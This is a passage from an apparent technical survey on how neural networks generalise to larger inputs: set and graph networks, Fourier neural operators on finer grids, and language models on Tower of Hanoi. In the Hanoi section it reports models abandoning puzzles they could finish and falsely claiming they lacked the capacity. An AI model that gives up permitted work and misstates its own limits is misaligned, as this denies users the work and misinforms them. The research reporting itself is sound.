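Duplication preserves the mean but doubles the sum. Padding with zeros preserves the sum but halves the mean, because the same total is now divided by four instead of two. Both leave the largest entry unchanged here, but padding does so only because the entries are positive. Padding (−1, −3) raises the largest entry from −1 to 0.

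A model is compatible with one of these rules if it gives the same answer for all inputs that the rule treats as the same. The one-weight model that learned to multiply the sum of ten numbers by 0.1 is compatible with padding, but the mean it was supposed to compute is compatible with duplication.

Duplication also makes it possible to compare lists of any two lengths. Repeating each entry of (1, 3) three times and each entry of (1, 2, 3) twice gives two lists of six entries, (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). These differ by 1 in two of the six places, so the average difference is 1/3.

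The model must be continuous as well as compatible, because two scans of a chair are never exact copies of each other. Continuity means that close inputs get close answers, however large the inputs are. In the strongest version, the answers differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs, with the same L at every size. Levin and colleagues prove that if a model has both properties, its answers for growing samples of an object converge to its answer for the object itself. For lists under duplication, that object is a probability distribution. For graphs, it is a graphon, a function that gives the density of edges between any two kinds of node.

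The largest entry of a list shows why continuity is a separate condition. Changing one entry in a list of 1,000 zeros to 1 creates an average difference of only 0.001 between the old and new lists, but it raises the largest entry from 0 to 1. With a million entries, the average difference is even smaller and the largest entry still rises by 1, so no single L works for every length. If distance instead means the largest difference between corresponding entries, the two lists are 1 apart and the problem disappears.

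The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Majority is compatible with duplication but not continuous, because the answer jumps where the share of 1s passes one half. Transformers still generalise well on it. Parity is not compatible with duplication, since duplicating each bit of 1 0 gives 1 1 0 0, which changes the number of 1s from odd to even. Levin and colleagues offer no rule for ordinary text, where it is unclear what it would mean for a short text and a long one to be nearly the same.

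### Which networks qualify

Standard networks for sets apply one small network to each element, combine the results, and pass the outcome through a second small network. They differ in how they combine the results:

| Network | Combines by | Zero-padding | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet | Sum | Qualifies if the first small network turns zero into zero | Not compatible |
| Normalised DeepSet | Mean | Not compatible | Qualifies |
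| PointNet | Maximum | Not compatible | Compatible, but continuous only if distance means the largest difference |

This is visible even before training. Levin and colleagues gave randomly initialised networks larger and larger sets of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The normalised DeepSet's output converged to the predicted limit, with an error that shrank like one over the square root of the set's size. The outputs of the other two diverged. PointNet's did so because a bell curve has no upper limit, so the maximum keeps growing with the sample size.

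Duplicating a graph replaces each node with several copies that have the same connections. Networks whose nodes exchange messages with their neighbours qualify, under some conditions on how they combine the messages. Invariant Graph Networks, which are built from linear layers that ignore the order of the nodes, do not qualify because those layers are incompatible with duplication. Levin and colleagues replaced them with compatible layers to make GGNN, then restricted the layers further to get a continuous version.

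One experiment tested GGNN and its continuous version on complete graphs in which every edge has weight 1/2 and on random graphs in which each edge is present with probability 1/2. Both kinds of graph have the same limit as they grow. GGNN gave a constant output on the complete graphs, as a compatible network must. Its outputs on the random graphs did not approach that value, while those of the continuous version did.

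Rotating a point cloud should also leave the network's output unchanged. The existing design DS-CI roughly meets the requirements once its sums are replaced by averages, but it compares all pairs of points, so its computation grows with the square of their number. Levin and colleagues propose a design that needs less computation. It first rotates each cloud to line up with its main axes and then applies a normalised DeepSet. This design is continuous except at special shapes, such as those with two equally long axes, where a tiny change can swap the axes. Any method that first rotates its input to a standard position has some exceptions of this kind.

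### The mean wins one task and the maximum another

They then trained networks of similar size at one input size and tested them on larger inputs:

| Task | Training size | Largest test size | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a statistical property of the distribution behind a sample | 500 points | 4,500 | Normalised DeepSet |
| Find the greatest distance from the origin among points on a circle | 20 points | 200 | PointNet |
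| Measure the density of weighted triangles at each node | 50 nodes | 2,000 | Continuous GGNN |
| Estimate how much the shapes of a chair and a sofa differ | 20 points | 500 | Normalised DS-CI |

In the first task, the networks predicted entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and mutual information, which measures how much one part of the data reveals about another. All three set networks did about equally well at 500 points. At 4,500 points, the DeepSet's outputs were far too large, and the normalised DeepSet clearly beat PointNet in one version of the task. In the second task, PointNet did better than the normalised DeepSet, because the greatest distance depends on a single point, which has little effect on an average.

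The triangle task shows a limit of the theory, because a network can behave consistently across sizes and still be wrong at all of them. The message-passing network meets the theory's conditions but did poorly, because it can't express triangle density well enough.

No design suits every task, because two quantities computed from the same data can change differently as the data grows. In a network of friendships, adding someone with no friends lowers the density of triangles but not their number. Duplicating everyone multiplies the number of triangles by eight and leaves their density unchanged. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* suggests duplication for point clouds and dense graphs, and zero-padding for sparse graphs and for proportions, such as the shares of different species in a forest, where adding a species with no members changes nothing. So the designer has to know something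 about the answer before choosing how the network adds up its inputs.

### Counting edges

A network with a suitable design can still learn the wrong rule. One example is the one-layer edge counter in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. Each node outputs a + w × (its number of neighbours), and the network adds up the outputs. On a graph with n nodes and m edges, the total is na + 2wm, because each edge is counted at both of its nodes. The count is right for all graphs only if a = 0 and w = 1/2.

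Suppose all the training graphs are rings, which have as many edges as nodes. Any solution of a + 2w = 1 then fits, including a = 1 and w = 0, which counts nodes instead of edges. That rule is right on rings of every size, so adding larger rings to the training data does not rule it out. On a complete graph of ten nodes, it gives 10 edges instead of 45.

As with the mean of ten numbers, training from a random start has no chance of reaching the correct solution exactly. The same is true whenever all training graphs have the same ratio of nodes to edges. If the ratios differ, only the correct solution fits the training graphs, and training this simple model will find it. According to the paper, varying the ratio isn't enough for networks with several non-linear layers, which can fail at new sizes even after training on a wide variety of sizes.

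The failure is consistent with the theory of compatible networks because this network's design isn't compatible with zero-padding. Adding an isolated node leaves the number of edges unchanged, but it adds a to the network's total. A compatible design would force a = 0, and a single training graph with at least one edge would then fix w.

### Unfamiliar neighbourhoods

For deeper networks, the paper considers which parts of a node's surroundings can affect its output. If nodes have no features of their own, one layer can use a node's number of neighbours. Two layers can also use how many neighbours each of those neighbours has, and so on. Nodes whose surroundings match in this sense always get the same output, but with a few extra layers, a network can give each type of surroundings any output, independently of the others.

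Therefore, if every large graph contains some type of surroundings that never occurs in the small ones, some weights solve the task perfectly on small graphs but make arbitrarily large errors on large ones. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such weights, so the researchers tested this separately. They labelled random graphs with the output of a "teacher" network with random weights, then trained a "student" network to match it. Because the two networks were of the same type, some setting of the student's weights gives the right output at every graph size.

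The students trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes in which each pair was connected with probability 0.3, and their error on new graphs of that size was almost zero. When the graphs grew to 150 nodes at the same probability, the average number of neighbours rose from about 13 to 45, and the error rose too. When the researchers lowered the probability to keep the number of neighbours constant, the students did much better on the larger graphs. At 100 nodes, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives about 15 neighbours per node, close to the average in the training graphs. Deeper students did worse, probably because they can detect more about each node's surroundings, including more that differs from the training graphs.

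Under the duplication rule, random graphs of 50 and 150 nodes with the same edge probability are nearly the same object. The student networks distinguished between them because they sum messages instead of averaging them. The teacher also sums messages, so a student that averaged them would have had trouble matching its outputs.

On real data the pattern is less clear. The researchers took seven collections of graphs, each with two classes to tell apart, trained on the smaller half of the graphs and tested on the largest tenth. The second column measures how different the nodes' surroundings are in small and large graphs, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (nothing in common):

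| Collection | Difference in surroundings | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1 | 56.5% | 41.1% |
| Twitch (social) | 1 | 69.7% | 60.5% |
| IMDB (social) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% |

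Accuracy fell in all three social collections, as expected. But among the other four, the measure doesn't separate the collections where accuracy fell from those where it didn't. Something other than unfamiliar surroundings must affect accuracy there. Perhaps the classes themselves look different in large molecules.

Unlabelled large graphs can help networks work on large graphs. When the networks first learned to describe each node's surroundings in both small and large graphs, their average accuracy on the large ones rose from 63.5% to 67.5%. Without this step, their average accuracy on small graphs was 70.0%.

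### How large the training inputs must be

*Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* quantifies how much training on larger inputs helps. It draws small random samples from two inputs and counts the inputs as close if the samples look alike. Drawing entries with replacement matches the duplication rule, because (1, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 3) both give 1 half the time and 3 half the time. For zero-padding, the method randomly assigns the entries to a fixed number of bins and adds up each bin, so extra zeros make no difference.

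The resulting bounds all have the same form. The worst error at any size is at most the worst error on inputs of up to n elements, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. How fast it shrinks depends on what one assumes about the true rule and the learned one:

| Both rules are | Extra term, up to constants | Reduction when n goes from 1,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous under duplication, on graphs | exp(−(log n)^(1/3)) | 1.6-fold |
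| Transformers that ignore the order of their tokens | 1/√n | 32-fold |
| Continuous under random binning | 1/√n | 32-fold |
| Polynomials of fixed degree that duplication leaves unchanged | 1/n | 1,000-fold |

The first rate is too slow to be of much practical use, and the paper notes that slow rates are expected for graphs in general. Triangle density belongs in the last row. For such densities, the earlier framework of Levin and colleagues gives a rate of only (log n)^(−1/4), which falls by about 16% over the same range.

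The transformer result assumes exact arithmetic and a final step that averages over all tokens. It doesn't apply to addition or copying, because these transformers ignore order. It does suggest that random sampling could save computation. Attention over a million tokens compares about a trillion pairs, while attention over a random sample of 10,000 of them compares only 100 million, and the answer should change by a constant times 1%.

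These bounds still depend on the worst error at sizes up to n, which no one can measure by testing random inputs. Similar bounds hold for the average error if the data at each size are samples from the same collection of underlying objects.

### How many examples

A small extra term does not help if the error at the training size is large. Tahmasebi and Weber study rules that keep the same pattern weights at every size, and they calculate how many examples it takes to make that error small. They also scale the patterns so that the gap between two rules is the same at all sizes. A learned rule's error on larger inputs then exactly equals its error at the training size.

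The difficulty is the number of patterns. In a set of single numbers, one pattern is the average of x³y over pairs of elements, which has order 4 because it multiplies four factors. Patterns of order k correspond to the ways of writing k as a sum of positive whole numbers, so x³y corresponds to 3 + 1. A set of two numbers has only 51 patterns of order 100, because each pattern can involve at most two elements, while a set of 100 or more numbers has 190,569,292.

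With N examples, a learner can estimate the weights of fewer than N patterns, so it has to ignore those above some order k. In large sets the number of patterns grows roughly exponentially in √k, which means k can grow only like (log N)². The remaining error depends on how much the ignored patterns contribute:

| Contribution of patterns above order k | Error for sets of one fixed size n | Error for sets, one bound for all sizes | Error for graphs, one bound for all sizes |
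|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−τ) | N^(−τ/(τ+n)) | (log N)^(−2τ) | (log N / log log N)^(−τ) |
| exp(−ak^ν) | About 1/N | About 1/N if ν > 1/2 | About 1/N if ν > 1 |

Here τ, a and ν are positive constants that describe the true rule. Graphs need a faster decline because they have many more patterns of each order. For sets whose elements are lists of r numbers, the exponent 2τ becomes τ(r + 1)/r and the threshold 1/2 becomes r/(r + 1).

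Tahmasebi and Weber call the gap in the first row an exponential separation between learning at one size and learning across sizes. That is correct as N goes to infinity, but the exponent in the power law depends on the input size. With τ = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples for sets of two numbers, 2,048 times as many for sets of ten, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many for sets of 100. Under the logarithmic law, which is slower in that limit, going from a million examples to about 300 million halves the error.

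The separation comes from requiring one bound to hold for every training size, including sizes large enough for all the patterns to appear. It does not come from applying a rule to larger inputs, which adds no error under these assumptions. But if the true weights change even slightly as inputs grow, some error remains no matter how many examples the learner sees at one size.

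## Differential equations on finer grids

Tahmasebi and Weber had to assume that the true rule stays the same at every size. In physics it usually does, because a differential equation doesn't depend on the grid used to solve it. A flow has a speed at every point in space, whether a computer stores it at 64×64 points or 256×256. Some networks for such problems accept any grid, but they usually lose accuracy on grids other than the one they trained on, including coarser ones.

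### From one function to another

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the current state of a fluid to a later state. In *Neural Operator*, Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the general design and test it on three standard problems. The first is Burgers' equation, a simple model of waves that steepen. The second is Darcy flow, in which fluid seeps through porous ground and the network must predict the pressure from how easily the ground lets fluid through. The third is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids in general.

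On a 256×256 grid, the network predicted a flow in 0.005 seconds, while the conventional solver that produced the training data took 2.2 seconds. That solver is slow on fine grids, so a network that could train on coarse grids and then run on fine ones would save a lot of computing time.

### Inside a Fourier layer

The best-known design, the Fourier neural operator, treats its input as a sum of waves. Take the function 3 + 2cos(2πx) + cos(10πx) for x between 0 and 1, stored at 16 points. One layer does four things:

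1. It computes how much of each wave the input contains. Here that is 3 of the constant, 2 of the wave with one cycle and 1 of the wave with five.
2. It keeps only the slowest waves, say those with up to two cycles, and multiplies each amount by a learned number. If the numbers are 1, 0.5 and 4, the amounts become 3, 1 and 0.
3. It adds the waves up again at every grid point, which gives 3 + cos(2πx).
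4. At every point, it adds a learned multiple of the original value and a learned constant. It then passes the result through a fixed curve, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

This layer has five learned numbers whether the grid has 16 points or 16,000, because each multiplier applies to a whole wave and the other two numbers are the same at every point. The amounts in the first step are averages over the grid, so a finer grid hardly changes them. Real layers have many values at each point, and their multipliers can also shift a wave sideways, but the number of weights still doesn't depend on the grid.

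### Trained at 64×64, tested at 256×256

"Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations" (2020) introduced the Fourier neural operator and reported that one trained on turbulent flows on a 64×64 grid could predict them on a 256×256 grid, which has 16 times as many points. The paper called this "zero-shot super-resolution" because the network trains on no examples at the higher resolution.

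Many researchers have assumed that this ability follows from the design. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) still describes it as the "immediate consequence" of discretisation invariance. Kovachki and colleagues define that property as requiring a network with a fixed number of weights to accept any set of input points, give an output at any point, and approach a limit as the input grid gets finer. The last requirement resembles the continuity in a limit space that Levin and colleagues use. Even this property isn't automatic. Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can neural operators always be continuously discretized?* that some smooth, reversible maps between function spaces have no continuous approximation by maps of the same kind on finite grids.

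Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, point out that discretisation invariance concerns only the input grid. A network can approach a limit that is wrong at output points where the training data had no answers. Suppose it trains on 64 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and its output at y is the right answer plus sin(64πy). The sine term is 1 or −1 halfway between neighbouring points but zero at the points themselves, so the training error is zero. A finer input grid only brings the network closer to the wrong function. Training on lists of a single length left the same ambiguity in the toy model of the mean.

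### An output made of coin flips

Subedi and Tewari proved that no learning method can always predict the correct output at points between those in its training grid. In their construction, the learner receives the whole input function v, so the input grid can't cause errors. The correct output at point y is s(y) · ∫₀¹ x·v(x) dx. For a given v, the integral is the same at every y, and s(y) is either +1 or −1, chosen in advance by a separate coin flip for each grid point.

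If v is 1 everywhere, the integral is 1/2, so the right output is 1/2 or −1/2 at every point. One training example reveals the signs at all the training points, so the learner can then be exactly right at those points for every input. It has learned nothing about the signs between them, where its best answer is 0, which gives a squared error of 1/4.

On a grid m times finer, only one point in m was in training. If a is the smallest value the inputs can take, the mean squared error is therefore at least

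(a²/4)(1 − 1/m).

For a = 1 and m = 4, that is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Neither more training examples nor a better network lowers it. The proof averages over all sign patterns, so it shows that every learner fails on some pattern, but not that any one pattern makes every learner fail, since a learner could guess a particular pattern by luck.

### When the output is smooth

Few physical quantities vary randomly from point to point, and smoothness is enough to make super-resolution work. Suppose that neither the true output nor the predicted one can differ by more than c·rᵅ between two points a distance r apart, where α is at most 1. This condition is called Hölder continuity. The error at a new point can then exceed the error at the nearest training point, a distance r away, by at most 2c·rᵅ.

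For a training grid with N points in each of d directions, Subedi and Tewari conclude that the mean squared error on any uniform grid that refines it is at most

2E + 8c²dᵅ/N²ᵅ,

where E is the error on the training grid. In one dimension, with c = 1, α = 1 and N = 64, the second term is about 0.002, and doubling N divides it by four. The bound is the same however fine the test grid is.

The bound is useful only if the prediction is smooth too. The network that adds sin(64πy) has slopes of about 200, so c is about 200 and the second term is almost 80, which is too large to guarantee anything. Under mild conditions, a Fourier neural operator's output is always smooth to some degree, but c depends on the learned weights, and fitting a coarse grid doesn't necessarily keep c small.

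Subedi and Tewari also trained Fourier neural operators on 128 points and measured the error relative to the size of the right answer:

| Problem | 128 points | 256 points | 512 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip outputs | 0.7% | 96% | 123% |
| Burgers' equation without viscosity | 5.8% | 16% | 20% |

In the first row, a network that was exact at the old points and output zero at all the new ones would have scored 71% and 87%, so the trained network's guesses at the new points were worse than zeros. Burgers' equation without viscosity is a more realistic case. Its solutions develop shocks, places where the value jumps, and the errors on finer grids were largest near them. Both problems were chosen to show failure, so the table can't be used to estimate how common failure is.

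### Waves too fast for the grid

In an earlier critique, *Spectral Neural Operators*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2022) looked for the cause inside the layers. They start from the fact that a grid of 2N + 1 points can represent waves with up to N cycles. On nine points, a wave with eight cycles takes exactly the same values as a wave with one. This confusion of fast waves with slow ones is called aliasing.

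The activation function at the end of a Fourier layer creates high-frequency waves even if the input has none, because cutting off the negative half of a wave leaves sharp corners. Fanaskov and Oseledets calculated that if the input is the highest-frequency wave the grid can represent, the part of the result that the grid can't represent is about 31% as large as the whole result. A network trained on a coarse grid learns to compensate for the resulting distortion. On a finer grid the distortion shrinks, so the compensation introduces an error. When Fanaskov and Oseledets trained a network to compute derivatives and then halved the grid spacing, its output changed by about 25% on average.

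They also objected to how others had tested super-resolution. If a function contains only waves with up to N cycles, 2N + 1 points determine it completely, so a finer grid adds no detail. In their own test, the functions on the finer grid contained faster waves than the training functions did. The Fourier neural operator, their own design and DeepONet, another well-known design, all failed this test, although simple numerical rules for derivatives pass it easily.

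A Fourier neural operator trained to integrate functions made of waves with frequencies 15 to 25 also failed on slower waves. Its error was 12% on new functions in the same frequency range and 100% at frequencies 5 to 15. This is a harsh test of size generalisation because it changes the frequencies in the functions as well as the number of points.

### How much accuracy a new grid costs

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-Invariance?*, measured the loss on a Navier–Stokes problem. They trained all the networks on a 64×64 grid and had them predict the flow one time step after another. The relative errors were:

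| Network | 32×32 | 64×64 (training) | 128×128 | 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 9.45% | 0.58% | 3.35% | 4.65% |
| The same, with a curve designed to avoid aliasing | 39.74% | 0.61% | 6.18% | 6.91% |
| CROP | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% |

The plain network's error at 128×128 was already three times its training-grid error after one time step, and it grew from there. Adding layers also increased the mismatch between grids. Avoiding aliasing in the curve didn't help, so aliasing there can't be the whole explanation.

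CROP, their own method, converts every input to an internal grid of fixed size, does most of the computation there, and converts the result back. The network in the middle therefore always works at the size it was trained on. This mostly avoids the problem of size generalisation rather than solving it, but it works for these flows.

In other measurements, the increase in error at new resolutions varies a good deal. In *SirenFNO* (2026), a plain Fourier neural operator was trained on Darcy flow at 32×32, and its error rose only from 7.3% at that resolution to 8.0% at 64×64. *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026) varied the resolution of the input along the boundary of a region. One network's error rose from 0.68% at 669 points, the training resolution, to 3.15% at 1,004 points and 8.37% at 286.

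### Separating the grid from its contents

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, ran the most systematic tests. They trained Fourier neural operators on Darcy flow at four resolutions and tested each at all four. The table gives the mean squared error in units of 0.0001, averaged over three random seeds:

| Trained at | Tested at 16×16 | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
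|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32×32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64×64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128×128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every network did best on its own grid. Sakarvadia and colleagues made the coarser grids by keeping every second, fourth or eighth point, so a network trained at 128×128 had seen answers for every point of the 16×16 grid. Its error there (lower left) was still almost seven times as high as on its own grid. Missing answers between grid points can't explain that increase, so the coarser input itself must have caused it.

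Two further experiments changed one thing at a time. The first removed all fast waves from the data and changed only the number of grid points. The networks' predictions contained fast waves that were in neither the training nor the test data. The second kept the grid at 128×128 and changed only which waves the data contained. The networks failed here too, mainly on the fast waves. Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations gave the same pattern.

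They then tried the remedies others had proposed. One adds a penalty during training for predictions that violate the differential equation. On all three problems, the networks did better without the penalty, and the heavier it was, the worse they did. CROP and a similar method, the convolutional neural operator, are designed to avoid aliasing. Both fitted the slow waves well but not waves faster than those in training.

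This verdict on CROP and the constant 0.54% error that Gao and colleagues measured can both be right, because the two groups were looking at different things. A total error mostly reflects the waves that carry the most energy, and in the Navier–Stokes data those are slow. On that problem, Sakarvadia and colleagues found that both methods had a lower average error than the plain network and their own recommended remedy. CROP would be a reasonable choice for predicting the overall flow, but a poor one for predicting the smallest eddies. Gao and colleagues agree that a network can't learn fine details from coarse data alone.

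### Training on several grids at once

Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend including examples at every resolution at which the network will have to work. In their cheapest mixture, 90% of the examples came from the coarsest grid and, judging by the size of the data, only about 2% from the finest. The networks remained competitive at all four resolutions. Compared with training on the same number of examples at the finest resolution only, this saved a lot of data but not always much time:

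| Problem | Reduction in data | Training time, finest grid only | Training time, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 96% | 0.33 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Burgers' equation | 98% | 6.03 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | 96% | 21.9 hours | 9.6 hours |

Zero-shot super-resolution was attractive because it would require only coarse data, and the mixture looks less favourable when compared with coarse data alone. For Darcy flow, it contains almost three times as many grid points as the same number of 16×16 examples, and the 2% of examples at 128×128 account for nearly half of the mixture's grid points. Producing those fine examples also requires running the slow solver on the fine grid.

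Since the network trains on fine examples, its success on fine grids is no longer zero-shot. The mixture also doesn't teach it to handle grids in general. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained networks on only two of the four resolutions, accuracy generally improved at those two but not consistently at the others. A network that has to work at 256×256 will therefore probably need some training examples at that resolution.

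## Tower of Hanoi with more disks in large language models

Researchers who train a neural operator know which grids it has seen. The training data of the leading language models are not public, so outside researchers don't know which puzzle sizes those models have seen. Because the Tower of Hanoi is famous, the data probably contain solutions for many sizes. Tests therefore can't show whether a language model handles a size it never saw. Researchers instead add disks and record where the model begins to fail.

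The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one.

The standard way to move n disks from the first peg to the third is recursive. The top n − 1 disks go to the second peg, the largest disk goes to the third, and then the n − 1 disks go on top of it. The smaller stacks move in the same way. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is the fewest possible. That is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

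Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer but hardly lengthens the question. Like the length test in SCAN, the puzzle therefore mainly tests whether a model can produce long outputs.

### The collapse at seven or eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. An answer counted as correct if all its moves were legal and the stack ended up on the third peg, even if it took more moves than necessary.

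Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. The first mistake usually came early, around move 40 to 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. With twelve disks, Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50. If it had followed one procedure with a constant chance of error at each move, its first mistake would have come, on average, at the same point with twelve disks as with ten.

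Two other findings were harder to explain. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same size when the researchers put the recursive algorithm in the prompt.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the results as new evidence for the old criticism that these models don't reason reliably beyond their training data. The results do show unreliable reasoning, but nobody can check whether ten disks lie beyond the training data.

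### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design had caused the collapse. One of its objections was that the models scored zero on unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's researchers accepted this and dropped those sizes, but pointed out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

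The main objection was that models stop because a full list of moves would be too long. Lawsen cites a model that broke off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". However, a move takes about ten tokens, so all 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution fit in 64,000 tokens, and the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the actual token limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write.

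In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistakes come far too early for the token limit to explain them. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable next token, in case random choices had caused the mistakes. It did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% before.

This reply deals with the actual limit but not with the one the models may wrongly expect. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often that happens. They gave six models puzzles of up to twelve disks, all well within the models' token limits, and had a panel of language models sort the failures. A failure counted as giving up if the model abandoned the puzzle and claimed that it lacked the capacity to finish:

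| Model | Share of failures that were giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The two models at the top, which Apple's researchers studied most closely, refused nearly all of the largest puzzles, so Lawsen was largely right about them. But Lawsen's explanation doesn't apply to the other models, which mostly tried and made mistakes. It also doesn't explain illegal moves near the start of a list. Apple's researchers kept only answers in the requested format, which may have removed many refusals from their data.

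Giving up seems to be a tendency that training can change. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions whose chains of thought contained no such doubts, and it gave up less than half as often. Its accuracy also improved more than it did after training on all the correct solutions, including those with doubts, so extra practice at the puzzle can't fully explain the improvement.

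### Solving the puzzle in stages

The limit on output length doesn't fully explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro fails at Tower of Hanoi with more disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, though the exact point is uncertain because they tested a single model with only ten attempts per size.

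Solving the puzzle in stages also has a drawback, because the recursive solution requires remembering which smaller stacks are still waiting to move. Each new request shows the disks but not this list, so the model has to work out again where it is in the procedure. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

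The same model did very well on solvable versions of River Crossing. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 correct moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. So a larger puzzle is not always harder, and a model that can write 200 correct moves in one puzzle may fail within 50 moves in another.

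### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote recursive programs with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen calls these tests preliminary because they included too few trials for reliable statistics.

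A correct program works for any number of disks, so the model doesn't have to write more for 15 disks than for five. The result is convincing evidence that the models can state the procedure, but only weak evidence that they could have discovered it, because the same few lines appear in many textbooks.

Shojaee and colleagues object that a student who can get an integral from software hasn't shown an understanding of integration. That is a fair reason to forbid tools in a test of step-by-step reasoning, but the program is still relevant to whether the model knows the algorithm. A model that knows the algorithm but can't carry it out reliably would gain nothing from having it in the prompt, so Apple's most surprising result is what one would expect.

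The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Lawsen's test measures whether a model can state a rule that is correct at every size, while Apple's measures whether it can apply that rule hundreds of times in a row. A person who knows the rule would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves on paper, but would likely notice an illegal move and go back.

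### How small errors add up

Small errors add up over the moves of a puzzle as they do over the close carries in a long sum. If mistakes are independent and the model never repairs them, 99.9% accuracy per move gives it about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of solving ten disks:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
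| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show that a model has switched to a different way of solving the puzzle. The simulated solver follows the algorithm at every size, yet in the 99% column its accuracy falls from 73% to 8% with three more disks. This is a counterexample to the suggestion in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) that a model which really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while an abrupt drop points to pattern matching.

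A constant error rate per move can't explain all of Apple's results, however. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, a constant error rate would let it solve 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. It must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. Giving up, taking shortcuts, or making more mistakes in longer texts would each have this effect.

The assumption that mistakes are never repaired also matters. In the Tower of Hanoi, the goal can be reached from every legal position in at most 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a model that checked its position could recover from a legal but unhelpful move. The maze networks similarly recovered when researchers erased their internal state.

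### A million moves without an error

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle if it had to get every move right first time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless solved it without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought.

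They called the model separately for every move. Each call contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. The strategy does not require recursion. With an even number of disks, the smallest disk moves one peg to the right on every odd-numbered move, or back to the first peg if it is on the third. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

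For each move, the surrounding program collected at least three answers and continued until one of them was three votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

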